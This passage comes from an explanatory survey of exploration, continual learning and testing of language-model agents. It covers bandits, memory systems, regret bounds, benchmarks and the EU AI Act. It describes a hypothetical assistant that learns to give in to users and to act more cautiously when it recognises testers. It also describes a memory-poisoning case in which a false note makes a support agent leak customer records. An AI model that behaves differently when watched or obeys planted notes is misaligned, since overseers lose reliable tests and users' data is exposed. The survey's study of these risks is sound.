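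Average reward can hide how often an algorithm abandons the best option. In the table, greedy earned as much on average as Thompson sampling, although a quarter of its runs stopped choosing the best option and none of Thompson sampling's did. Greedy gains reward in every run by not exploring, which offsets its losses in the few runs where it settles on a worse option.

For example, suppose a careful learner has a regret of 20 after 300 rounds and 40 after 10,000, in every run. A greedy learner has a regret of 5 in 90% of runs, but in the other 10% it settles on a worse option and loses 0.2 per round. After 300 rounds, the greedy learner's average regret is 10.5, about half the careful learner's. After 10,000 rounds, it is about 205, five times the careful learner's. A test with ten runs would also have a 35% chance of including none of the runs in which the greedy learner settles on the worse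 option.

The written reasoning of the model trained to match UCB shows why it was greedy. In round $t$, UCB adds a bonus of $0.5\sqrt{\ln t/N}$ to the average reward of an option it has tried $N$ times. In 98% of its explanations, the model used $\ln(N+1)$ in place of $\ln t$. For an option tried twice, UCB's bonus is 0.54 in round 10 and 0.84 in round 300, and it keeps growing until UCB tries the option again. The model's bonus stays at 0.37, so the model may never retry an option that starts badly by chance. Late in a run, UCB nearly always picks the best-looking option, so the model could earn most of its points by doing the same.

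Supervised fine-tuning had a different weakness. A model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 made arithmetic mistakes when rewards were negative, and then often did not use its own calculations.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning increased exploration. The models were initially too greedy and often failed to act on their own correct reasoning. Training them on reasoning they had generated reduced both problems. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because Qwen chose the best-looking option in only 65% of rounds before training and so could earn more by exploring less. In each case, training probably moved the model towards whatever earned more reward over the length of a training run.

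### Option names as a prior

UCB treats its options as interchangeable, but a language model also reads their names. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice of three options that always paid about 75, 50 and 25, with no noise in most tests. The names were random strings, ranks such as "Highest", flattering or unflattering adjectives, or descriptions such as "Arid Desert". In the misleading versions, the best and worst options swapped names. The table gives regret for random strings and ranks, from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

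| Learner | Random strings | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Without noise, trying each option once is enough to identify the best. Qwen and OLMo often didn't do that, and instead kept choosing the option called "Highest" after receiving 25 from it. Gemini was much harder to mislead, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes and the descriptions pointed to the wrong item.

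The models explored far more when all the rewards were negative, as if any positive reward were a good result. A warning about misleading names helped a little, and an instruction to explore helped more, but both usually increased regret when the names were helpful. With only ten runs per condition, the smaller differences are uncertain.

The names act as a strong prior. In ordinary life "Productive Grassland" usually yields more than "Arid Desert", so a model that relies on names will often beat UCB. A developer who tests an agent only on options whose names match their rewards can't tell how much of its low regret comes from learning.

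### Reasoning models and recent agents

Extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, helps with some parts of these tasks more than others. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. In its task, one of four buttons turned red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then named the biased one. Samples earned no reward, so this isn't a standard bandit problem.

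The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, as did the best models, such as GPT-5 mini. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but reduced losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose samples less well than people did.

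The benefit of reasoning also depends on the model. On a synthetic task in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's average regret from 0.029 to 0.005, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 already had a regret of 0.007 without it.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested some of the newest models in a simulated laboratory, with reasoning off or at a minimal setting. An agent had 60 noisy measurements to search 160,000 candidates, and could use each one to try a new candidate or re-test an old one. The score was the true value of the agent's final choice, so earlier mistakes didn't count as they would in cumulative regret.

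A simple scripted rule averaged 7.87 on an artificial landscape where the best candidate had a value of 8.76, using 24% of its measurements for re-tests. All five models did worse, averaging 7.62 to 7.76. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements for re-tests, and GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often relied on a single reading that was high by chance. On real data for one protein, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.36 and the scripted rule scored 6.09, though that lead is uncertain.

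On the same protein, DeepSeek tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. It and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose much better when given a list of untried candidates, but on the artificial landscape, a summary of past readings barely changed how much the models re-tested. Their main difficulty was thinking of something new to try, and a bandit game can't measure that because it supplies the options.

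*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 attempts by frontier agents to train other language models. The agents carried out the training reliably, but changed their strategy in only 2.1% of the steps from one training run to the next. A single instruction partway through an attempt improved results by up to 17.4 points on the same budget.

The 2024 conclusion that language models barely explore without help is out of date as a general claim, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB1 on neutrally named options. But Austin and colleagues adapted their prompt, including its summary, from the one that had worked for GPT-4, so their result doesn't show that the model could have matched UCB1 without that help. Each result applies only to the model, prompt and reasoning setting tested, and a developer who changes any of them has to measure again.

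A developer can also leave the exploration to an algorithm with a proven guarantee. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared bandit methods on tasks such as sorting bank customers' complaints, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 as the language models. Numerical algorithms that received the text as a list of numbers were at least as accurate as methods that consulted a language model for every decision, at a fraction of the cost. The language models did better on some film recommendation problems where the reward depended on the meaning of the text, with a regret of 2.6 compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. LinUCB did better where the reward was a simple weighted sum of numerical features. In that case its regret bound also applies, and the model that turns text into numbers can stay frozen.

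## Learning that lasts beyond one context

A language model with fixed weights loses what it learned in a context when that context ends, and this alone is enough to make its regret grow linearly over a long deployment. Suppose an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database. It needs ten queries to work out how the tables are organised, and two more to answer each question. If each of 40 questions comes in a new session, the agent makes 480 queries, whereas it would make 90 if it could keep what it learned in the first session.

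*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, describes the possible remedies with one formula. Let $\theta_n$ be the model's weights, $s_n$ whatever else the agent keeps, such as notes, and $e_n$ its latest experience. A learning step is then

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

Memory systems change $s_n$ and leave the weights alone, while fine-tuning changes $\theta_n$.

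### Notes and retrieved memories

The simplest remedy is to let the agent write notes and read them in later sessions. *Memento* (2025) shows how this changes the behaviour of a frozen model. The agent keeps a memory $M$ of past cases. In situation $s$, it retrieves case $c$ with probability $\mu(c\mid s,M)$, and the model then chooses an action after reading that case. The overall policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s,M)=\sum_{c\in M}\mu(c\mid s,M)\,p_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid s,c).$$

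Suppose the memory holds two cases. The model acts correctly 90% of the time after reading the first and 30% of the time after reading the second. If the agent retrieves each equally often, it is right 60% of the time. Learning to retrieve the first case nine times out of ten raises this to 84% without changing $p_{\text{LLM}}$. *Memento-Skills* (2026) adds a writing step, in which the agent uses feedback to revise the skill it has just retrieved and tried.

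The rule for using the memory can itself be an online learner. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), a version of UCB chooses how much to retrieve and when to consolidate or forget, and learns from whether each task succeeded. With GPT-4.1-mini, it raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over an existing memory system, and the model read 11% to 24% fewer tokens. UCB's standard regret bound doesn't automatically apply, because it assumes that earlier choices don't affect the average reward of each option. Deleting a memory can violate that assumption, since the agent can't retrieve it later.

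Notes also have to fit into the context, and as the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, a model can't read arbitrarily many retrieved documents at once. The more notes an agent has stored, the more it relies on retrieving the right ones.

### Training on the agent's own experience

A developer can instead put the experience into the weights, as Cursor does every few hours with Composer. One method is context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a given text as it makes with that text in its context. The agent could learn from its notes during the day, and the developer could distil what it learned into the weights overnight.

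The classic difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989: training a network on a new task can overwrite what it knew about an old one. A single gradient step shows why. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ on the new task changes the loss on the old one by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

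Training on a new task improves performance on the old one if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, worsens it if they point in opposite directions, and barely changes it if they are perpendicular. Many remedies follow from this, such as mixing old examples into the new data or penalising changes to weights that mattered for old tasks.

Forgetting seems to be a smaller problem for large pretrained models than the older literature suggests. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites findings that wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, and that pretraining helps more as models grow. Often the network still contains the old knowledge, and retraining only its output layer recovers most of the lost performance. The essay also argues that language models go through several training stages on very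 different data, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. This is good evidence about stages that a developer plans and tests, but weaker evidence about frequent updates on one user's activity, where nobody has chosen the data to protect old skills.

Transfer may be the harder problem. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models can't yet do this reliably in a wholly new domain, according to the essay. They often learn a new task well in context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned beyond that context.

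### Weights that change while the model reads

Fine-tuning happens between sessions. In test-time training, the network updates some of its weights while it reads, so the text in front of it becomes training data. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start with a simplified network that sees only the previous token. Its loss on token $x_t$ is the usual next-token loss,

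$$\ell_t(W) = -\ln p_W(x_t\mid x_{t-1}),$$

and after each token it takes the step

$$W_t = W_{t-1}-\eta\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1}).$$

This is online gradient descent, one of the standard online learners. The network predicts token $t$ with weights $W_{t-1}$, sees the actual token, incurs the loss and updates before it predicts the next one. Its average loss over the text is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1}),$$

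which is the learner's total loss from the definition of regret, divided by $T$.

Tandon and colleagues also use this average as the loss for ordinary training. They let the network update itself on each training text, then adjust the initial weights $W_0$ to lower the average. An older method, dynamic evaluation, trains $W_0$ as if it would never change. In the simplified network, dynamic evaluation did only slightly better than no test-time training, while the new method nearly matched a transformer that can attend to the whole text.

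If the loss were convex, with gradients no larger than $G$, regret against any fixed weights $W^*$ would be at most

$$\frac{\lVert W_0-W^*\rVert^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}.$$

With $G=1$, a distance of 1 and 10,000 tokens, the best learning rate is 0.01 and the bound is 100. As in Khodak and colleagues' result, a better starting point lowers the bound. The real network's loss isn't convex, so the formula only suggests why a trained $W_0$ should help.

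The full system updates once per batch of about 1,000 tokens, and its attention window covers about the last 8,000. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each block there also has an extra layer that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pretraining. With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, the system had a slightly lower average loss than an ordinary transformer and processed text 2.7 times as fast.

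The self-updating network was much worse than the ordinary transformer at recalling details. It found a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, while the transformer found it 99% of the time. Christiano's worry about points earned on trivia applies almost literally, since one token out of 128,000 barely affects the total loss, even if it is the only one the user needs.

The system also trains on its own output once it has written enough to fill a batch. The loss on those tokens isn't feedback from the world, because the network generated them. A model that writes a false statement and then trains on it becomes more likely to repeat it, and its measured loss goes down.

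Computation is another obstacle. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that taking full gradients of the next-token loss through every adapted layer would require a lot of computation and prevent the network from processing text in parallel chunks.

What the model learns through this form of test-time training doesn't outlast the context either, because each new text starts again from $W_0$. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts it as a kind of in-context learning. The paper describes a transformer as a system with two extreme speeds, where attention responds to every token and the layers that store long-term knowledge never change after training. It proposes filling in the range between them with a chain of memory blocks that update at different intervals, for example every 1,000, 30,000 and 1 million tokens. When new text overwrites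 something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it and can pass it back.

Behrouz and colleagues' architecture, Hope, combines this memory with a component that learns its own update rule. They report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language. Whether the learning persists depends on the variant, since one resets its faster blocks at the end of each context. Letting a network control its own updates can also make it unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying component to images, needed a scheme to control the step size.

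### Byrnes's argument about imitation

All these methods need someone to build an update step. Steven Byrnes, who had earlier doubted Kosoy's claims about regret bounds, argued in a March 2026 post that a network could not learn to do without one by imitating a system that learns. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. A system that learns over the long run, such as a network learning to play an Atari game from scratch, keeps changing its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones over millions of steps.
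2. Suppose a transformer learns to predict this system's moves from a record of the whole process, and the developer then freezes it. From then on it can represent new learning only in its activations.
3. To keep improving beyond anything in the record, it would have to work out what the original system's further weight updates would lead to.
4. In practice, the only way to find out what millions of updates of a large learning algorithm lead to is to carry them out.
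5. A frozen transformer can imitate a small number of updates in its activations, but not millions.

The transformer might therefore play as well as the original did at any point in the record, but it wouldn't go on to discover better strategies. Byrnes makes the same point about people. A language model may imitate someone who knows no category theory, or the same person after a month of study. But to imitate how that person learns, well enough to continue through years of work on a new field, it would have to simulate all the changes in their brain.

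Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because the learning algorithm would be among its hypotheses. The argument is about what fits into a real network, and it is compatible with the theorem that transformers can closely represent algorithms such as LinUCB. With five options, plain UCB stores only ten numbers, a count and an average for each option, which fit easily into a network's activations. But the state of a deep reinforcement learner includes all its weights.

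Several commenters disputed the fifth premise. One argued that a language model doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass through its layers, because it can write down an insight and read it again later. The stored activations for that text could play much the same role as updated weights.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data that contains no linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes argues that the model has to rebuild this chain each time it produces a token. Its notes don't help, because it has to interpret them from scratch too. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to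 write explanations suited to its own early layers. Nobody had run the experiment. They therefore disagreed about whether any text could make a deep new subject usable within one forward pass.

A commenter cited work in which a network trained on another agent's learning history seemed to outperform that agent, but withdrew the claim because the network had probably also been trained on the agent's later, better play. Byrnes suggested a cleaner test, which was to cut the record off well before the original agent stops improving and see whether the imitator continues to improve. One commenter reported something similar on a very small scale, using a recurrent network that imitated UCB over 50 steps and kept learning up to step 100. UCB's state is tiny, so this result doesn't settle whether the same would happen with larger learners.

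Cole Wyeth agrees that in-context learning alone probably won't be enough, but leans towards the view that small additions would be, such as occasional fine-tuning or distilling the model's own reasoning into its weights. Byrnes answers that the learning would then come from the training loop, which gathers data and updates weights, and not from imitation. Byrnes doubts that such a loop would let a closed group of language models absorb new concepts they had invented, but treats that as a separate question. Wyeth sees no reason in principle why a model couldn't learn by imitation to run such a learning algorithm. Byrnes concedes a limited version, in which someone first writes down a family of learning algorithms and imitation then identifies the right one.

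For regret bounds, much of this disagreement is only about terminology. A guarantee has to cover whatever makes an agent's learning last, whether that is the loop that fine-tunes it or the procedure that writes and retrieves its notes. A guarantee for a long-run learner would be enough only if a frozen network could imitate that learner and the imitation error were bounded.

### What a guarantee should measure

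Ordinary (static) regret suits a deployment where one policy stays the best, such as work on a database whose layout never changes, while dynamic regret suits one where the layout changes from time to time. An agent could do well by either measure and still forget things its users expect it to know. If it learns to process invoices in January, handles only payroll for the rest of the year and forgets how to process invoices, the forgetting doesn't raise its regret, because no invoice arrives to produce a loss.

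Forgetting does matter for regret when tasks return. Under log loss, a learner that uses a mixture over sequences of rules has regret against any sequence of at most $\log_2$ of one over the sequence's prior weight, which is its code length in bits under that prior. Suppose there are about a million possible rules, so naming one takes 20 bits, and the right rule changes 100 times. If each of the 101 stretches could need any rule, naming them all takes 2,020 bits. If the world only alternates between two rules, naming the two takes 40 bits and saying which applies takes one bit per stretch, for a total of 141 bits. Both cases need the same number of extra bits to specify when the changes happen. Remembering old rules can therefore give a learner a much better guarantee, but only if those rules return.

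A developer who cares about retention for its own sake has to measure it separately, for example as the current loss on old tasks minus the loss just after the agent learned them. The definition in *Continual Learning Exam* requires both that the agent perform better on later tasks and that it keep useful abilities it already had.

In 2023, David Abel and colleagues formally defined continual reinforcement learning as a property of the problem, not the agent. They fix a set of basic behaviours and treat an agent as searching among them. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops searching. For example, if the basic behaviours are "always follow expert A" and "always follow expert B", and the better expert keeps changing, the best agent never stops switching between them. Whether a frozen network counts as searching depends on which basic behaviours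 are chosen. If they are fixed responses to the current input, a frozen network that adapts to its context may go on searching for ever. If the network itself is one of them, it has already stopped. Weights are not part of the definition, so the definition alone is no reason to prefer an agent that updates them.

### A conditional bound for agents with memory

At least one regret theorem covers frozen agents that learn through memory. In *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that reflects on feedback, writes reusable policies, checks them and chooses among them in later tasks. They compare its expected total loss with that of the best alternative procedure in a class, where each alternative takes its own actions and builds its own memory from the start. This standard is stricter than ordinary regret because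 it counts what an agent loses by falling into a trap, as does the standard Plaut and colleagues use.

In simplified form, regret over $T$ tasks is at most

$$U_T + A_T + T\big(\delta_T+(1-\rho)^k\big)+\kappa B_T.$$

- $U_T$ covers several costs, chiefly that of learning which stored policy to use. It comes from a relative of Hedge that allows the list of policies to grow.
- $A_T$ counts the tasks that pass before useful policies exist.
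- $\delta_T$ is how far those policies fall short of the ones they stand in for.
- $\rho$ is the lowest probability that one attempt at writing a policy produces a useful one, so $(1-\rho)^k$ limits the probability that $k$ attempts all fail.
- $\kappa B_T$ allows for differences between the real agent and the idealised algorithm in the proof.

If each attempt has at least a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is at most about 1.2%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that all 20 fail is about 82%, and the bound is nearly useless. For regret to be sublinear, $k$ must keep growing, $\delta_T$ must shrink to zero, and the other terms must grow more slowly than $T$.

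Li and colleagues proved all their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They also constructed an agent that meets every condition, which shows that the conditions can all hold at once. Over 10,100 tasks, its regret is at most about 370, compared with 10,100 for an agent that never reflects. However, the agent works with prepared templates in an artificial setting. Li and colleagues leave it to whoever applies the theorem to establish a lower bound on $\rho$ and bounds for the remaining terms for a real language-model agent.

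No comparable theorem seems to exist for a language agent that updates its own weights. The obstacles are non-convex losses and loss of plasticity, as in continual retraining. So no regret bound is known to hold for any language agent now in use, whether it learns through notes or through its weights.

### Benchmarks that measure improvement

Most benchmarks start a model afresh for each problem, so they can't measure whether it learns from experience. Joining existing problems into a sequence wouldn't help, because solving one teaches little about the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six kinds of task whose instances share a hidden structure. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables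 and changes formats, so some of what the agent learned is now wrong.

A high total score may only mean that the model was strong to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once with a reset after every instance. If $\bar r_{\text{mem}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{reset}}$ are the average rewards and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible, the normalised gain is

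$$\frac{\bar r_{\text{mem}}-\bar r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{reset}}}.$$

A gain of 25% means experience removed a quarter of the gap between the memoryless system and a perfect score. This measure doesn't test for sublinear regret, which would require the remaining gap to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. The table gives some results, averaged over the six tasks.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
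|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

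Keeping the full history in the context did at least as well as the dedicated memory systems. Many of the margins of error are between 3 and 9 points, so the tie between Mem0 and full history is more informative than the exact ranking. The runs were also fairly short, with a few dozen instances in most tasks. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on the benchmark, Asawa (2026) acknowledges that longer runs might put more strain on this approach, which works only while the history fits in the context.

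The talk gives an example of each of two typical failures. In a sales task, a model lowered its forecast after feedback that it was too high. When new feedback showed that the forecast was now too low, the model had lost the earlier feedback and returned to its original figure instead of trying one in between. In an epidemiology task, a model with a notepad failed to use definitions in its notes because it treated them as belonging to a different study, although they did apply. Asawa and colleagues have not yet tested systems that update their weights, though Asawa personally expects such methods to matter most.

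*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks with five levels each, set in professional roles from finance to healthcare, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. All the agents have frozen weights but can keep notes and skills from task to task. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol cleared 33.2% of the levels.

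Those scores were for agents that received feedback after a failure and could try once more. Across 17 combinations of model and software, the feedback and second try raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points over a single attempt. The increase includes both the benefit of a second try and any lessons that carried over to later levels, so it doesn't measure lasting learning.

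The best agent's results could be explained without any learning between levels. A system with a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, regardless of experience, would clear about 46% of all levels and complete about 24% of the tasks, very close to Opus 5's results. But later levels may be harder, so a constant pass rate could hide some improvement. Running the same agent with its memory erased before each level, as Asawa and colleagues do, would show whether experience from earlier levels helps.

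## Testing a system that keeps changing

An agent that learns from one session to the next is harder to test than a frozen one, because anything it learns can make earlier test results out of date. If a developer freezes a model before testing it, users get the model that the developer tested.

### What 3,000 successful trials show

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs independently from the distribution the model will encounter in use, and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is about 5% for $p = 0.1\%$. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, $n$ trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit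 to about 0.16%.

This limit requires no theory of how the model works, but it applies only to one version and one distribution of inputs. Suppose an update changes the distribution of outcomes by a total variation distance of $\tau$. The probability of any event, including a failure, then changes by at most $\tau$, so the limit becomes

$$0.1\% + \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, the limit is 1.1%, eleven times as high as before. Small changes can also add up. Composer's five-hour cycle allows 144 updates in 30 days, and if each has a $\tau$ of 0.001, the limit rises to about 14.5%.

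The assurance therefore lasts only while somebody knows that $\tau$ is small, which is hard to establish. If the only outcomes are "success" and "failure", $\tau$ is the change in the failure rate, and measuring it takes about as many trials as a new test. If an outcome is the full text of an answer, the developer can estimate $\tau$ from the probabilities that the two versions assign to sampled answers. But $\tau$ is then close to 1 even for an update that harmlessly rewords every answer.

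For rare failures, it is more useful to limit the ratio by which an update can raise any answer's probability. If no answer becomes more than twice as likely, a failure rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.2%. But these ratios multiply across the tokens of a long answer. If an update makes every token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely.

The alternative is to test every version, as Cursor does before it releases a checkpoint. With many versions, some will pass by luck. A version with a failure rate just above 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, so if all 144 versions in a month had that rate, about seven would pass. To be 95% confident about all of them, the tester needs about 8,000 failure-free trials per version, or 1.15 million a month. The test inputs also have to be new each time, or the updates may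 fit the model to the test.

### Tests compared with regret bounds

A regret bound still holds as the learner changes, but it limits only how much the learner's total loss can exceed that of the best alternative. Over 10,000 rounds with 16 experts, Hedge's bound allows 118 extra errors, which may all come in one bad period. If the best expert is often wrong, Hedge may be too. So low regret does not imply a failure rate below 0.1%, overall or in any particular round.

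A test with no failures doesn't imply low regret. Suppose that one of two alternatives never fails, and that the inputs keep the distribution used in the test. A frozen model with a failure rate of 0.1% then has an expected regret of $0.001T$, while Hedge's bound grows only with $\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 rounds, the frozen model's expected regret is 10 and Hedge's bound is 59, so the test gives the better assurance. Hedge's bound is lower after about 350,000 rounds, and by 10 million rounds it is about 1,860, compared with an expected regret of 10,000 for the frozen model. If the inputs change, the frozen model may fail every time, but Hedge's bound stays the same.

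Neither assurance is strong enough for irreversible failures, because even a 0.1% failure rate makes at least one failure almost certain over 10,000 uses.

### How learning makes an evaluation out of date

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current safety testing and regulation depend on models being frozen. A government institute tests a fixed model, and its report stays valid until the next release. If the model learns from its users, it soon differs from the one described in the report.

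The article's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Its weights then update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The article describes what could happen over the next six months:

- Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
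- Most users who object to a refusal have honest reasons. CodeBot learns that giving in satisfies people, and it refuses less often.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and becomes more cautious with testers than with ordinary users.

These scenarios are hypothetical. The second is the most convincing because it follows from the feedback itself. Suppose that 97 of every 100 users who object are honest, and that all 100 are satisfied when CodeBot complies. The feedback then contains no sign of the harm that the other three do, so a learner with low regret on this feedback would learn to comply every time. The third scenario can also arise without continual learning, because a model can learn to recognise tests during ordinary training and keep that ability after it is frozen.

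Repeating the tests throughout deployment may not solve the problem, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, because the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. A developer could prevent this by testing a copy with its updates switched off and then deleting the copy, but the result would apply only to the model as it was when copied.

The article proposes several remedies, none of them fully developed:

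- Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from its tested state, with an automatic re-evaluation if it goes further. This amounts to a limit on $\tau$, so it needs a way to measure drift that reflects failures.
- Developers could log what the model learns. This would help investigators after an incident but would not prevent one.
- Developers could separate a stable part of the model, which holds the safety behaviour, from a part that learns. In current models both depend on the same weights. Fixing some layers, as Tandon and colleagues did, doesn't fully separate them, because the layers that change still affect the output.
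- Regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous monitoring.

The article also suggests monitoring the model's internal features. If researchers knew which ones produce refusals, perhaps 50 of them, a program could check after every batch of updates whether they were still intact. This might reveal a decline before the model's behaviour changed, and it wouldn't require sampling a vast range of prompts. But researchers have no mature methods for tracking such features while a model learns.

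### Frozen models with a memory

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats memory as a separate and easier case, because the weights stay the same and an operator can delete a harmful document. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Deleting a document helps when something has gone wrong, but a frozen model with persistent memory can still behave differently from the model the tester saw.

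Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write a deployed system's behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is everything built around it, including its prompt, tools and memory, and $C$ is the setting, including its users and the people who oversee it. Freezing fixes only $M$. Suppose a support agent starts with an empty memory and refuses in 3,000 trials to show one customer's records to another. After its release, a caller claims that staff at a certain branch may see any record, and the agent saves this as a note. From then on it may hand over records to anyone who mentions that branch. Its weights haven't changed, but the 3,000 trials say nothing about an agent that has read this note.

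A tester can partly address this by running each trial with a memory sampled from real use. The 0.1% limit then applies to agents with memories of that kind, but only until the memories change again.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue more generally that anyone making a claim about alignment should state which level their evidence comes from. They distinguish four levels: the model's training, its responses to fixed inputs, its behaviour over a whole interaction, and its use within an organisation. For example, one hospital might pass doctors' questions about drug interactions straight to a model, while another has the same model ask about allergies and current medication first. Testing the model alone would not reveal any difference between these two systems, although the second is probably safer.

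They also checked 16 well-known benchmarks. None scored whether a system helps users verify an answer, and only one gave any weight to users' control over how the system reaches it. In a separate experiment, they tested three models in four set-ups, and people who didn't know which set-up was which rated 180 transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 2, a prompt designed to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for such help from 0.42 to 2.00. The same prompt had no detectable effect on GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 in every set-up.

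With 15 transcripts for each combination, the experiment could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o, but the difference between the two models is large. This suggests that testers can't assume a prompt will affect one model the way it affects another. The experiment varied prompts but not memory, so only the general argument supports including memory in tests.

### Testing the whole learning process

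A tester can also treat the agent and its update rule together as the fixed object, since the rule can stay the same while the agent learns, as it does in Hedge. Each trial is then a complete simulated deployment, which fails if anything serious goes wrong at any point. Thirty trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such deployments fail, and 3,000 would lower the limit to 0.1%.

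Simulating whole deployments covers whatever the agent learns along the way, which a test of one version does not. But simulating thousands of six-month deployments would be very expensive. The simulated users would also have to react to a changing agent as real users do, and Cursor found that people are hard to simulate.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. Under *Article 43*, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. But changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble,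 adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes.

The Act therefore permits continual learning within limits. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, since changes beyond them could create new risks. These limits serve much the same purpose as a bound on $\tau$, but the Act does not quantify them. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broader one leaves more room for learning but requires the provider to assess a wider range of possible systems before release.

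One of CERRE's examples is a recruitment system that its operator regularly retrains on the last twelve months of applications. The new data is of the same kind as the old, but the system's accuracy may shift between demographic groups, so it is unclear whether the retraining counts as a substantial modification. An overall test could easily miss such a shift. If a group makes up 5% of 3,000 trials without a failure, only 150 trials cover it, and the upper limit on its failure rate is about 2%, compared with 0.1% for the whole set.

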